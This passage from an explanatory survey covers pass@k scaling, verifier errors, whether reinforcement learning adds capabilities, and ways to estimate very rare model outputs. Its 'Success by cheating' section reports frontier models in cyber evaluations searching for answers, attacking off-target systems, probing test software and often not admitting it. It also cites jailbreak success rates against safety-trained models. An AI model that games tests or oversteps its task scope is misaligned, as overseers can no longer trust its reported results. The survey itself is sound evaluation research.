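because multiplying by (1 − p)^k only replaces β with β + k. The identity B(x, y) = Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x + y), where Γ is the extension of the factorial to fractions, turns this into

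F(k) = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · [Γ(β + k) / Γ(α + β + k)] ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · k^(−α)

for large k. The exponent is α, the parameter that controls how the tasks pile up near zero, and β affects only the constant in front. If α = 0.3, ten times as many attempts multiply the failure rate by 10^(−0.3), which is almost exactly one half. The table takes α = 0.3 and β = 1, and compares this spread of difficulties with a benchmark whose tasks all have the same average success rate, 23.1%.

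| Attempts per task | Unsolved if difficulty varies | Unsolved if all tasks are equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 10 | 44.1% | 7.3% |
| 100 | 22.5% | 4 in a trillion |
| 1,000 | 11.3% | effectively none |
| 10,000 | 5.7% | effectively none |

Measured exponents are in this region. For the Pythia models on MATH, Schaeffer and colleagues report values from 0.19 for the smallest model to 0.37 for the largest. In *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, Levi (2024) derived the same kind of curve from a Beta distribution of failure probabilities and fitted an exponent of about 0.35 to Brown and colleagues' data. Levi also shows that a model fits those data well if it assumes that all tasks are equally hard but successive attempts are increasingly correlated, so that 10,000 attempts are equivalent to far fewer independent ones. The average curve alone can't distinguish between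 the two explanations. The exponential decline on individual problems supports differences in difficulty, as does Brown and colleagues' use of independent samples.

The power law disappears when a set contains no very hard tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues also tested jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with a harmful request it should refuse. Llama 3 8B eventually complied with all 159 test prompts, and its curve rose faster than any power law. A power law also can't continue forever on a real benchmark. A set of 128 problems has a hardest one, and once only a few remain unsolved, the curve depends on those few. If the model has no chance of solving some of them, the curve levels off below 100%.

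When the exponent is below 1 and a fixed budget must cover many tasks, working on each task until it is solved brings steeply diminishing returns, because the hard tasks use up the budget (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026). With an exponent of 0.3 and a large supply of tasks, ten times the budget solves only twice as many tasks. Their paper, *More Bang for the Buck*, proves that the best policy for independent attempts is to try each unsolved task once, then repeat. With a large enough supply of tasks, the number solved then grows in proportion to the budget. The same policy suits a safety tester who wants to find as many successful jailbreaks as possible.

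### Predicting large k from few samples

A developer with hundreds of millions of users may need to know pass@k for a k far too large to test. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) compared ways to extrapolate it from fewer attempts. They took existing sets of 10,000 attempts per problem on MATH, CodeContests and a collection of harmful requests, gave each method a small part of the data and checked its forecasts against the rest.

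The most common way to forecast pass@k at larger k is to plot it against k on logarithmic scales and extend a straight line. Kazdan and colleagues object that ordinary regression assumes independent observations, whereas these points all come from the same samples. Some of the forecast pass rates exceeded 100%.

A trend fitted to only a few attempts can also mislead, because the hardest tasks have little effect on it. Suppose the true failure rate after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.1, which describes many tasks that are solved quickly and a few that are rarely solved. It falls from 100% at one attempt to 17% at ten. A power law through those two points predicts that 0.08% of tasks will remain unsolved after 10,000 attempts, but the true figure is 4%.

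Kazdan and colleagues instead estimate the distribution of difficulties. They assume that success probabilities follow a Beta distribution and choose the α and β that make the observed counts of successes most probable. A problem with no successes in 50 attempts is then evidence of a low success rate, which need not be zero. An earlier method from Schaeffer and colleagues sorts the observed rates into bins before fitting the distribution, and it consistently underestimated pass@k at large k. Kazdan and colleagues also give each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, because learning whether an easy problem has a success rate of 25% or 75% barely improves a forecast at k = 1,000.

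Their forecasts were the most accurate across the models and datasets they tried, but this may not hold elsewhere. Iyengar used a similar Beta model with 32 samples per problem to predict coverage up to 8,192 attempts on MATH and CodeContests. Its average error was 3.3 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a power law. The choice of power law may explain part of the disagreement, because the formula exp(ak^b) that Brown and colleagues fitted can't exceed 100%, unlike the straight line that Kazdan and colleagues criticize.

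If the real difficulties don't follow a Beta distribution, the forecast will converge to the wrong number however many samples are used. Kazdan and colleagues also could not check success rates below one in 10,000, and they point out that large developers need forecasts for values of k several orders of magnitude higher. Their method applies only to independent attempts, so it doesn't cover programs that learn from feedback or attackers who adapt their prompts.

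### Producing a correct answer and picking it out

A user who needs one answer must work out which attempt is correct, so a high pass@k isn't enough. When Brown and colleagues increased the number of samples per MATH problem from 100 to 10,000 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pass@k rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They also tried selecting an answer automatically, either by taking the most common one or by using a reward model, which is a model trained to score answers. Over the same increase in samples, the best method's success rate rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. A majority vote can't select a correct answer that appears in one sample out of a thousand, because a more common wrong answer will win.

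A proof checker solves this problem by accepting only valid proofs. Most other verifiers make mistakes, and Iyengar derives a formula for their effect. Let the verifier accept a share τ of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones. One attempt is then both correct and accepted with probability a = τp, and the verifier accepts it, right or wrong, with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). If the user submits one of the accepted answers at random, the chance of submitting a correct one after N attempts is

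S_N = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The bracketed term is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer, and a/s is the share of accepted answers that are correct. More attempts push the bracketed term towards 1 but don't change a/s, so the chance of ending up with a correct answer can't exceed a/s. The table shows a task with p = 0.01 and a verifier that accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones.

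| Attempts | At least one correct answer exists | The submitted answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 43.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 50.3% |

The verifier's errors make almost no difference when there are few attempts, but they halve the success rate when there are many. The ceiling is lower for harder tasks. At p = 0.001, the same verifier accepts about ten wrong answers for every correct one, and the ceiling is 9%. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports this effect in mathematics, finding that the more samples a model needed before the verifier accepted one, the more often the accepted answer was wrong. Language models used as judges underestimated the problem. A forecast that ignores the ceiling will keep predicting growth after the success rate has levelled off. In Iyengar's simulations with an imperfect verifier, a power law's forecasts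 were off by 7.6 percentage points on average, and the formula's by 1.9.

Asking more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar tested eight language-model judges on a set of MATH problems and found that a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of them. Taking a majority vote of nine judge calls instead of using a single call made almost no difference there. The judges' errors overlapped less on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the majority vote added 4.8 percentage points with 64 samples per question.

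More attempts can make matters worse if wrong answers do harm. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had models write programs for HumanEval until one passed the original unit tests, then checked it against a much larger set of tests. They gave each correct program a reward of 1, subtracted a penalty for each faulty one that had passed, and gave nothing when no program passed. Even with no deduction for compute, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Easy problems yield correct programs early, so later passes come increasingly from hard problems, where a program that passes is more likely to be faulty. For some weak models with a high penalty, the best number was zero.

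Stroebl and colleagues found that among programs that passed the tests, those from weaker models were more likely to be wrong. Even with unlimited attempts, some of these models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o. Iyengar measured how many wrong programs pass the tests, and found that 1.5% did for the weak Vicuna-7B and 31% for GPT-4o. Both results can hold because a strong model makes fewer mistakes, even though they are harder to catch. For example, if a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, about 3% of its passing programs are wrong. The figure is about 12% for a weak model that is right 10% of the time and has 1.5% of its wrong programs pass.

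Verifier errors can also distort pass@k, because testers often use the same unit tests to grade the attempts. If a model cannot solve a task but one in 1,000 of its wrong programs passes the tests, its measured pass@10,000 on that task will be almost 100%. Stroebl and colleagues could detect the problem only because they had the larger set of tests.

Tests that reject correct programs make a model look weaker than it is. Brown and colleagues ran the CodeContests tests on programs that the dataset lists as correct, and at least one of those programs failed for 35 of 122 problems. On SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests whose results for the same program varied between runs, so more attempts give faulty programs more chances to pass. Removing those problems left the results at 250 attempts much the same.

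## Does a rare success count as a capability?

A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts may have an ability that it rarely uses, or it may have been lucky. Researchers have argued about this mainly when discussing reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a standard way of training models to reason. In RLVR, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes successful attempts more likely. If the base model could already solve the same problems given enough attempts, RLVR may have made it more reliable without teaching it anything new.

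### What reinforcement learning changes

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, programming and questions about images. Their mathematics tests used Llama 3.1 8B and the 7B, 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5, with 128 attempts per problem on some benchmarks and 1,024 on others. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and mathematics problems, the 32B base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

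Longer training widened the gap. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's results on 821 olympiad-level problems that were not in its RLVR training set.

| Training | Solved with one attempt | Solved with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

However, models trained with three of the six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared ended slightly above the base model on these problems at 256 attempts. The base model can also overtake the trained model after far fewer attempts than in their main experiments. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a mathematical version of Qwen2.5-7B with a common algorithm called GRPO. The base model overtook the trained model between four and eight attempts on one benchmark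 and by 16 on another.

Yue and colleagues infer that RLVR mostly raises the probability of answers the base model could already produce. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the 7B base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, although Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) also supports this view, finding that RLVR changes the distribution of outputs but not the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors.

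The way GRPO works helps explain the losses. For each problem, it draws a group of answers, often eight, and gives each a reward of 1 or 0. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. It then makes answers with positive results more probable and those with negative results less probable. If all eight answers fail, every difference is zero and the rewards provide no training signal for that problem.

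Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calculates that if the base model succeeds in 1% of attempts, 92% of groups of eight attempts will contain no success. Meanwhile, training on easier problems changes the same parameters and can make the rare solution rarer. Experiments with Qwen2.5-7B fit this account. The losses were concentrated on problems that the base model solved about 0.2% to 10% of the time.

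### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Some of the successes that base models reach only after many attempts may be guesses. If a question has 100 possible answers, one random guess has a 1% chance of being right, but 100 random guesses have a 63% chance of including the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would solve about 64% of the problems if it had 1,024 attempts at each. Guessing also favours the base model, because its answers usually vary more and repeating a wrong answer never helps.

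*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. The paper compares Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR. A small DeepSeek model judged each solution several times. When only the answers were scored, the base model caught up when both models had many attempts. When the reasoning was scored too, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is the stronger evidence, because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended. The effect was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

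They also prove that rewarding answers alone can improve reasoning. Let α be the probability that sound reasoning leads to a correct answer, β the probability that unsound reasoning does, and q the share of attempts with sound reasoning. In a large group, GRPO gives soundly reasoned attempts an average score of (1 − q)(α − β)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and gives unsoundly reasoned attempts an average of −q(α − β)/σ. Sound reasoning therefore becomes more common when α is greater than β. But if q is zero, there is no sound reasoning to reinforce, so the theorem is compatible with Yue and colleagues' view that the base model has to supply the solutions.

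Guessing probably explains much of the base model's recovery on AIME, but it can't explain the whole pattern. Wen and colleagues' judge requires reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, so a base model that skips steps can fail without having guessed. Yue and colleagues removed AIME problems that looked easy to guess, then checked by hand the reasoning on those that the 7B base model solved less than 5% of the time. For five of the six problems they could judge, at least one correct answer had sound reasoning behind it. Base models also overtook trained ones in programming, where a lucky guess would have to pass every unit test.

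### Gains and losses on individual problems

Critics also argue that the early experiments stopped training too soon. According to Wen and colleagues, the 2025 study *ProRL* found new reasoning patterns after prolonged training, and suggested that earlier work had used too few training steps and too narrow a range of tasks. *ProRL* also reported some loss at large k. Wen and colleagues cite another model whose pass@k improved for k up to 1,024, with a lasting lead in programming.

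An average can fall while a model learns to solve new problems, so Chen, Zheng and colleagues tracked individual problems. They sampled 256 answers to each problem before and after training. The trained model solved 38 of the 265 problems that the base model had never solved, but failed on 152 of the 711 that the base model had solved.

The losses are better established than the gains. Suppose training did not change the success rate on a problem and one of the 512 answers was correct. That answer was equally likely to come before or after training, so a single success is very weak evidence of a gain. If there were five correct answers, the probability that all five came after training would be about 3%. Only three of the 38 gains had five or more successes, compared with 32 of the 152 losses. Even those three could be due to chance, because if training had no effect, about three in every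 100 problems with five successes would have all five after training.

There is better evidence that RLVR can increase the range of problems a model can solve. Training only on problems where all eight sampled answers failed raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, although the base model could probably have solved many of those training problems with more attempts.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that whether RLVR creates new capabilities depends on what the model can do beforehand. Qu taught three small models to perform two operations on five-digit strings, moving the first digit to the end and adding three to the first digit. The models performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts at each. After RLVR, two of the models still solved none, while the third, Gemma-3-1B, solved 48%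 with a single attempt at each. According to its training logs, Gemma-3-1B had solved six of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before RLVR, so the training had some successes to reinforce.

Qu also gave one of the unsuccessful models, Qwen3-1.7B, 100 examples of combined operations before RLVR. The examples alone let it solve 18% of the test problems within 64 attempts, and RLVR raised this to 48%. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a similar pattern: reinforcement learning took a model from two-part problems to longer chains, but achieved nothing when the model had seen no combinations. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), by contrast, got models to combine skills they had learned separately. Qu's Gemma result suggests how both findings could be right, since a few successful combinations may occur by chance in one model and not in another.

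Other recent work shows that the outcome depends on how the model is trained. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly trained base model improved results at both one and 32 attempts. When the model was first trained on worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning improved only its single-attempt results. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) added a teacher's solutions to about 20 hard problems in each of three rounds of training. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5.

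Yue and colleagues' finding therefore holds up fairly well for the usual training recipe, but a base model's pass@k does not limit what training can achieve. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) makes the general point that pass@k describes sampling from the current model and neither predicts nor bounds its performance after training. Qu's experiment also shows why rare successes matter in practice. The six problems Gemma solved would have made no difference to an ordinary user, but they were enough for further training to build on.

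### Succeeding every time

Someone who uses an agent to process refunds needs it to work every time. Pass^k measures this kind of reliability as the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) applies it to agents that operate a computer. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass^k is p^k, so an agent that succeeds 90% of the time will complete ten runs in a row only 35% of the time.

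To estimate pass^k from n runs with c successes, a tester calculates C(c, k)/C(n, k), the share of k-run subsets that contain only successes. This estimate is correct on average but very noisy when n is close to k. With ten runs and k = 8, it is 2.2% for eight successes, 20% for nine and 100% for ten. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten runs, and interprets the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row will have a good experience. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8^8, or 16.8%.

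*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Some that nearly always found a solution eventually were very unlikely to succeed 20 times in a row:

| Model | At least one success in 20 | Estimated chance of 20 successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 93.9% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.4% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.8% | 22.0% |

GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single attempts, at 58.3%, but second on 20 successes in a row, at 46.9%. If it had a 58.3% chance of success on every task, its chance of 20 straight successes would be about 0.002%. Its successes must therefore come mostly from tasks that it almost always completes.

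Reliability is the right measure when failures do serious harm and nobody checks the output before it takes effect. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that inconsistent approvals or denials erode users' trust. It also recommends measuring whether an agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time, since variation makes auditing and budgeting harder. For an attacker who can discard failures unnoticed, pass@k is the better measure. In either case, k should match the number of attempts the user will make.

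### Success by cheating

A model can also complete a task without the ability the task was meant to test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, looked for such cases in its cybersecurity tests, where a model must find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as reaching the goal through a shortcut that the rules forbid or that is outside the task's scope. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers that were not the target and probed the testing software for the answer.

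All five models tried to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates of 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, and between 11.4% and 14.1% for three OpenAI models, over 475 runs per model. These rates include only attempts that an automated monitor detected, so the true rates may be higher, but many of the attempts may have failed. AISI also reads transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and says that to the best of its knowledge no cheating has inflated them.

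Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. The models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. This is evidence of a different and more worrying ability than the one being tested, and it would have been a mistake to count it as a solved task.

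How testers score cheating can greatly change a result. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports an estimate of 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success. The higher figure is beyond the range that METR considers reliable. The lower one may be too low, because the model might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly if it had been unable to cheat.

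Undetected cheating inflates pass@k more as the number of attempts grows, just as guessing and faulty unit tests do.

### What a success has to show

A tester has to rule out guessing and cheating before treating a rare success as evidence of a capability. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to an AIME problem twice in 1,000 attempts. Random guessing would have about a 26% chance of being right at least twice, so the count alone is weak evidence. Sound reasoning in both solutions would be much stronger evidence, provided the transcripts show that the model did not look up the answer or take it from the testing software.

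The success should also be repeatable. If the true rate is 0.2%, another 1,500 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one more success. If they do and the new solution is also sound, the tester can report that the model can solve the problem in roughly 1,500 attempts. The report should also say how the tester recognised the correct answer, since users may not be able to check it the same way.

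## How can very rare outputs be measured and forecast?

Plain sampling, which means drawing ordinary outputs and counting how many show a behaviour, requires very many draws when the behaviour is rare. If each output has probability p of showing it, n draws contain about np cases, and that count typically varies by about √(np) through chance. The relative error of the measured rate is therefore about 1/√(np). Getting the error down to 10% takes about 100 cases, which requires about 100/p draws.

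| True rate | Draws for a 95% chance of seeing one case | Draws to measure the rate to within 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 100 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 100 billion |

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure of about 100 billion draws for a one-in-a-billion event.

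Rates this low matter for a popular product. A behaviour with a probability of one in a million would occur about once a day in a service that answers a million requests a day, and about a thousand times a day in one that answers a billion. Deployment simulation could not measure this behaviour before release, because the lowest rate it can measure is about one in 200,000 messages.

Importance sampling and staged sampling can estimate the probability of a rare event with far fewer draws than direct sampling. Forecasting methods extrapolate from the requests a tester has tried to the much larger number that users will send.

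### The same request, 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used plain sampling to measure how much is missed by checking only one answer per request. They sent 313 harmful requests from a standard safety test, without jailbreaks, to five safety-trained models. They recorded each model's greedy answer to each request, then drew 10,000 answers at temperature 1. Another language model scored every answer from 0 to 1, and they counted a score of 0.75 or more as harmful.

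| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The extra samples also changed a safety ranking. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied on greedy answers, and with few samples Llama gave harmful answers to fewer requests. After about 1,000 samples per request, Llama had given harmful answers to more requests than Qwen. This can happen when one model fails fairly often on some requests and the other fails very rarely on many. Which model is safer then depends on how many times people will ask.

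The judge may have wrongly labelled some answers harmful. Such errors inflate these counts as attempts accumulate, just as faulty unit tests inflate pass@k. Olmo-3-7B's result limits the size of this effect. If the judge mislabelled harmless answers equally often for every request and every model, an error rate above about one in 50,000 would by itself have pushed Olmo's figure past 17.9%. At that error rate, Llama-3.1-8B's true figure would still be about 68%.

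### Importance sampling

Importance sampling saves draws by sampling from a second model, the proposal, that shows the behaviour often. The tester then corrects for the difference between the two models. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x, and q(x) the probability that the proposal gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. After n draws x₁, …, xₙ from the proposal, the estimate of the original model's rate is

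(1/n) · Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Each answer x is weighted by p(x)/q(x), its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal. An answer that the proposal gives 500 times as often as the original model therefore counts as 1/500 of a case. The estimate is correct on average because q(x) times the weight is p(x). This requires only that the proposal can produce every answer with the behaviour that the original model can produce.

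Suppose the original model shows a behaviour in one answer in 1,000, and the proposal shows it in half of its answers. Each proposal answer that shows it has a weight of 0.002. Of 1,000 draws from the proposal, about 500 show the behaviour, and the estimate is 500 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.001. Measuring this rate to within 10% takes about 100,000 draws from the original model but only about 100 from the proposal.

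The tester calculates an answer's weight by multiplying together the ratios of the two models' probabilities for each token, so small differences compound. If the proposal makes every token of a 500-token answer 2% more likely, the answer's weight is about one in 20,000.

Importance sampling works well only if the answers that show the behaviour have similar weights. Suppose the behaviour can take two forms, each with a probability of 0.0005 in the original model, so the true rate is 0.001. The proposal produces the first form 49.99% of the time and the second 0.01% of the time, so their weights are about 0.001 and 5. About 90% of runs with 1,000 draws contain no example of the second form and give an estimate near 0.0005, half the true rate. A run with one example gives about 0.0055, more than five times the true rate. The average over many runs is still right, but a tester who does only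 one run will usually underestimate the rate and see no sign of a problem in the data.

Yang and colleagues give a formula that separates the two sources of error. The variance of the estimate, divided by the square of the true rate, is

(1/n) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

Here r is the share of the proposal's answers that show the behaviour. χ² measures how unevenly the proposal has raised the probabilities of the different forms of the behaviour, and is zero if it has raised them all by the same factor. In the first example, r is 0.5 and χ² is zero, so 100 draws give an error of 10%. In the second, r is still 0.5 but χ² is about 1,250, so the same accuracy takes about 250,000 draws, more than twice as many as plain sampling needs.

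Angell and colleagues used an altered version of each model as the proposal. Stronger alterations produce more harmful answers but also more uneven weights. They therefore compared many settings on a tenth of the requests and chose the one closest to the ideal proposal, which would give only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the original model.

With 1,000 draws per request, most of their estimates agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. They report that importance sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer draws than plain sampling, and that 500 draws can be enough to estimate a rate of about one in 10,000. They also measured sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and the rate of invented facts in answers to harmless but leading questions. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest where the behaviour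 was rarest.

The comparison can't verify the lowest estimates. Ten harmful answers among 10,000 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%. A request with a true rate of one in 10,000 has a 37% chance of producing no harmful answers in 10,000 samples, and Angell and colleagues left requests that produced none out of the comparison. One of their estimates is five in a trillion, which is too low to check by counting. The method also requires access to a model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

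An accurate estimate for one request may still poorly predict what users will see, because small changes in wording can have a large effect. Angell and colleagues used the model Grok-3 to write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated rate of harmful answers was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst paraphrase. The worst of 25 paraphrases exaggerates the typical effect of rewording, but a user who keeps getting refusals can also try 25 wordings.

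### Testing the method at one in a billion

Yang and colleagues wanted to test importance sampling on much rarer events, so they chose events whose true probabilities they could calculate accurately. Most were the appearance of a particular token somewhere in an output of 10 to 50 tokens. Counting would take billions of outputs, but the model computes a probability for that token at every step, whether or not it picks it. The researchers added up those probabilities along each output, stopping if the token appeared. The average of this sum over many outputs is exactly the probability of the event. If a token has a probability of two in 100 billion at each of 50 steps, the sum is one in a billion, and the tester never has to see the token. For the rarest events, these reference values had a standard error of about 1%. (When the event is one known text, the model's token probabilities give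 the answer without any sampling.)

The Iterative Unalignment method trains a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often and penalises it for departing from the original model's probabilities. The penalty increases when the weights of the sampled outputs are too uneven and decreases when they are even enough. Checking hundreds of events takes a great deal of sampling, so the tests used two models that are tiny by current standards: GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a version of Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion).

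In tests on GPT-2 Small, the target events had probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million in 50-token outputs. Estimating these probabilities to within a factor of ten in 95% of runs took about 1,100 draws from the proposal, compared with 92 million from the original model. Training each proposal took another 38,400 outputs. Including training, the method used about 950 times less compute than plain sampling. For events as rare as one in a billion, 128 draws after training typically gave an estimate within a factor of 15 in 95% of runs.

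The gains were much smaller for events that required three particular tokens:

| Event on GPT-2 Small, outputs of 10 tokens | Probability | Plain samples needed | Proposal samples needed | Saving in total computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the", "was", "connect" in that order | 1 in 800,000 | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| "the", "was", "connect" in any order | 1 in 270,000 | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
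| "the", "was", "and" in that order | 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | none: about 60 times dearer |

The last event is common enough that plain sampling takes less compute than training a proposal. The event with no fixed order is harder than the ordered one because the proposal has to make every possible order more likely, and missing one produces the uneven weights described above.

The probability of harmful behaviour by an agent would be even harder to estimate, because such behaviour can take a huge number of forms and a tester can't simply add up its probability from one token to the next. The training also needs a signal that becomes stronger as the event becomes more likely. Yang and colleagues point out that if this signal misses some of the ways an event can happen, the penalty can't restore them, and the weights of the sampled outputs may look fine because the missed outputs never appear.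 Their results confirm that importance sampling can estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion, but only for simple events in small models.

### Reaching a rare event in stages

Staged sampling splits a very small probability into a product of larger ones. Suppose an event has a probability of one in a million, and a tester can find five intermediate levels on the way to it. Suppose also that one output in ten reaches the first level, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on through six steps, which gives 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Measuring a single rate of one in ten to within 10% takes 900 independent draws. The errors of the six steps combine, so measuring their product to within 10% takes about 5,400 draws per step, or 32,400 in total, compared with 100 million for plain sampling.

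The tester needs a score that rises as the output gets closer to the event. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, studied responses that waste computing power by running on too long or repeating themselves, so they could use a response's length or repetitiveness as the score. Their system, RareTrap, uses subset simulation, a method from engineering. It belongs to a family called sequential Monte Carlo, in which sampling proceeds in rounds and each round starts from the most extreme cases of the previous one. For length, it works as follows:

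1. Draw 1,000 random prompts, send them to the model and measure the responses.
2. Set the first level at the length that the longest 10% of responses reach, and keep the 100 prompts that produced them.
3. Make small random changes to the kept prompts. Accept a change only if the new response still reaches the level, and otherwise keep the previous prompt. Continue until there are 1,000 prompts again.
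4. Set a higher level in the same way and repeat, until at least 10% of the responses reach the target length.

The random changes follow a rule that preserves the relative probabilities of the prompts above each level. Without this rule, the search would find long responses but could not measure their probability. If the run passes k intermediate levels and a share s of the final 1,000 responses reaches the target, the estimated probability of reaching the target is 0.1ᵏ · s.

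In a test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the target was 20,000 tokens and the three intermediate levels were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. About a third of the responses in the last round reached the target, so the estimate was 0.1³ × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. The run took 3,700 requests, and plain sampling with that many would have found about one response that reached the target.

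These calculations somewhat overstate accuracy because the prompts in each round are altered copies of a few survivors, so they are similar and carry less information than independent draws. Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with plain sampling in four cases, with five runs of each. In all four, RareTrap's average estimate fell within plain sampling's 95% margin of error. They do not claim that the method is accurate for events too rare for this check. In 16 of 40 tests on models with public weights, the behaviour was so common that 200 plain samples were enough. Phi-4-reasoning ran past 20,000 tokens on all 200 prompts.

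The choice of prompts strongly affects the results. RareTrap needs prompts that it can change slightly, so it generates each one from a list of 200 random numbers. A fixed formula turns these numbers into 40 tokens, using a language model's representation of its vocabulary. The tokens need not form a sentence, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For Nemotron Nano 9B, the estimated probability of a response of at least 20,000 tokens was 54.5% when the formula used Nemotron's own vocabulary, but 0.9% when it used a small Qwen model's vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues warn that such figures can compare models on the same prompts but do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

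RareTrap and importance sampling also measure different things. For the models with public weights, Eshra and colleagues used greedy decoding, so each prompt had one response and the only randomness came from the choice of prompt. Angell and colleagues kept the request fixed and measured probabilities over the possible responses to it.

Many dangerous events don't come with a useful score. An agent either deletes important data or doesn't, as Yang and colleagues observe, and most harmless runs give no indication of how close they came. Even with a score, sampling by small changes can miss isolated cases. Yang and colleagues tested another such method, which makes small random changes to outputs, on their token events. It found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000, even with 38% more compute than their own method used.

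### Forecasting from the worst requests tested

A developer also has to worry about requests nobody has tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a request's elicitation probability as the probability that one sampled output shows the behaviour in question. They measure it for up to 1,000 requests and use the results to forecast the highest value among tens of thousands of requests.

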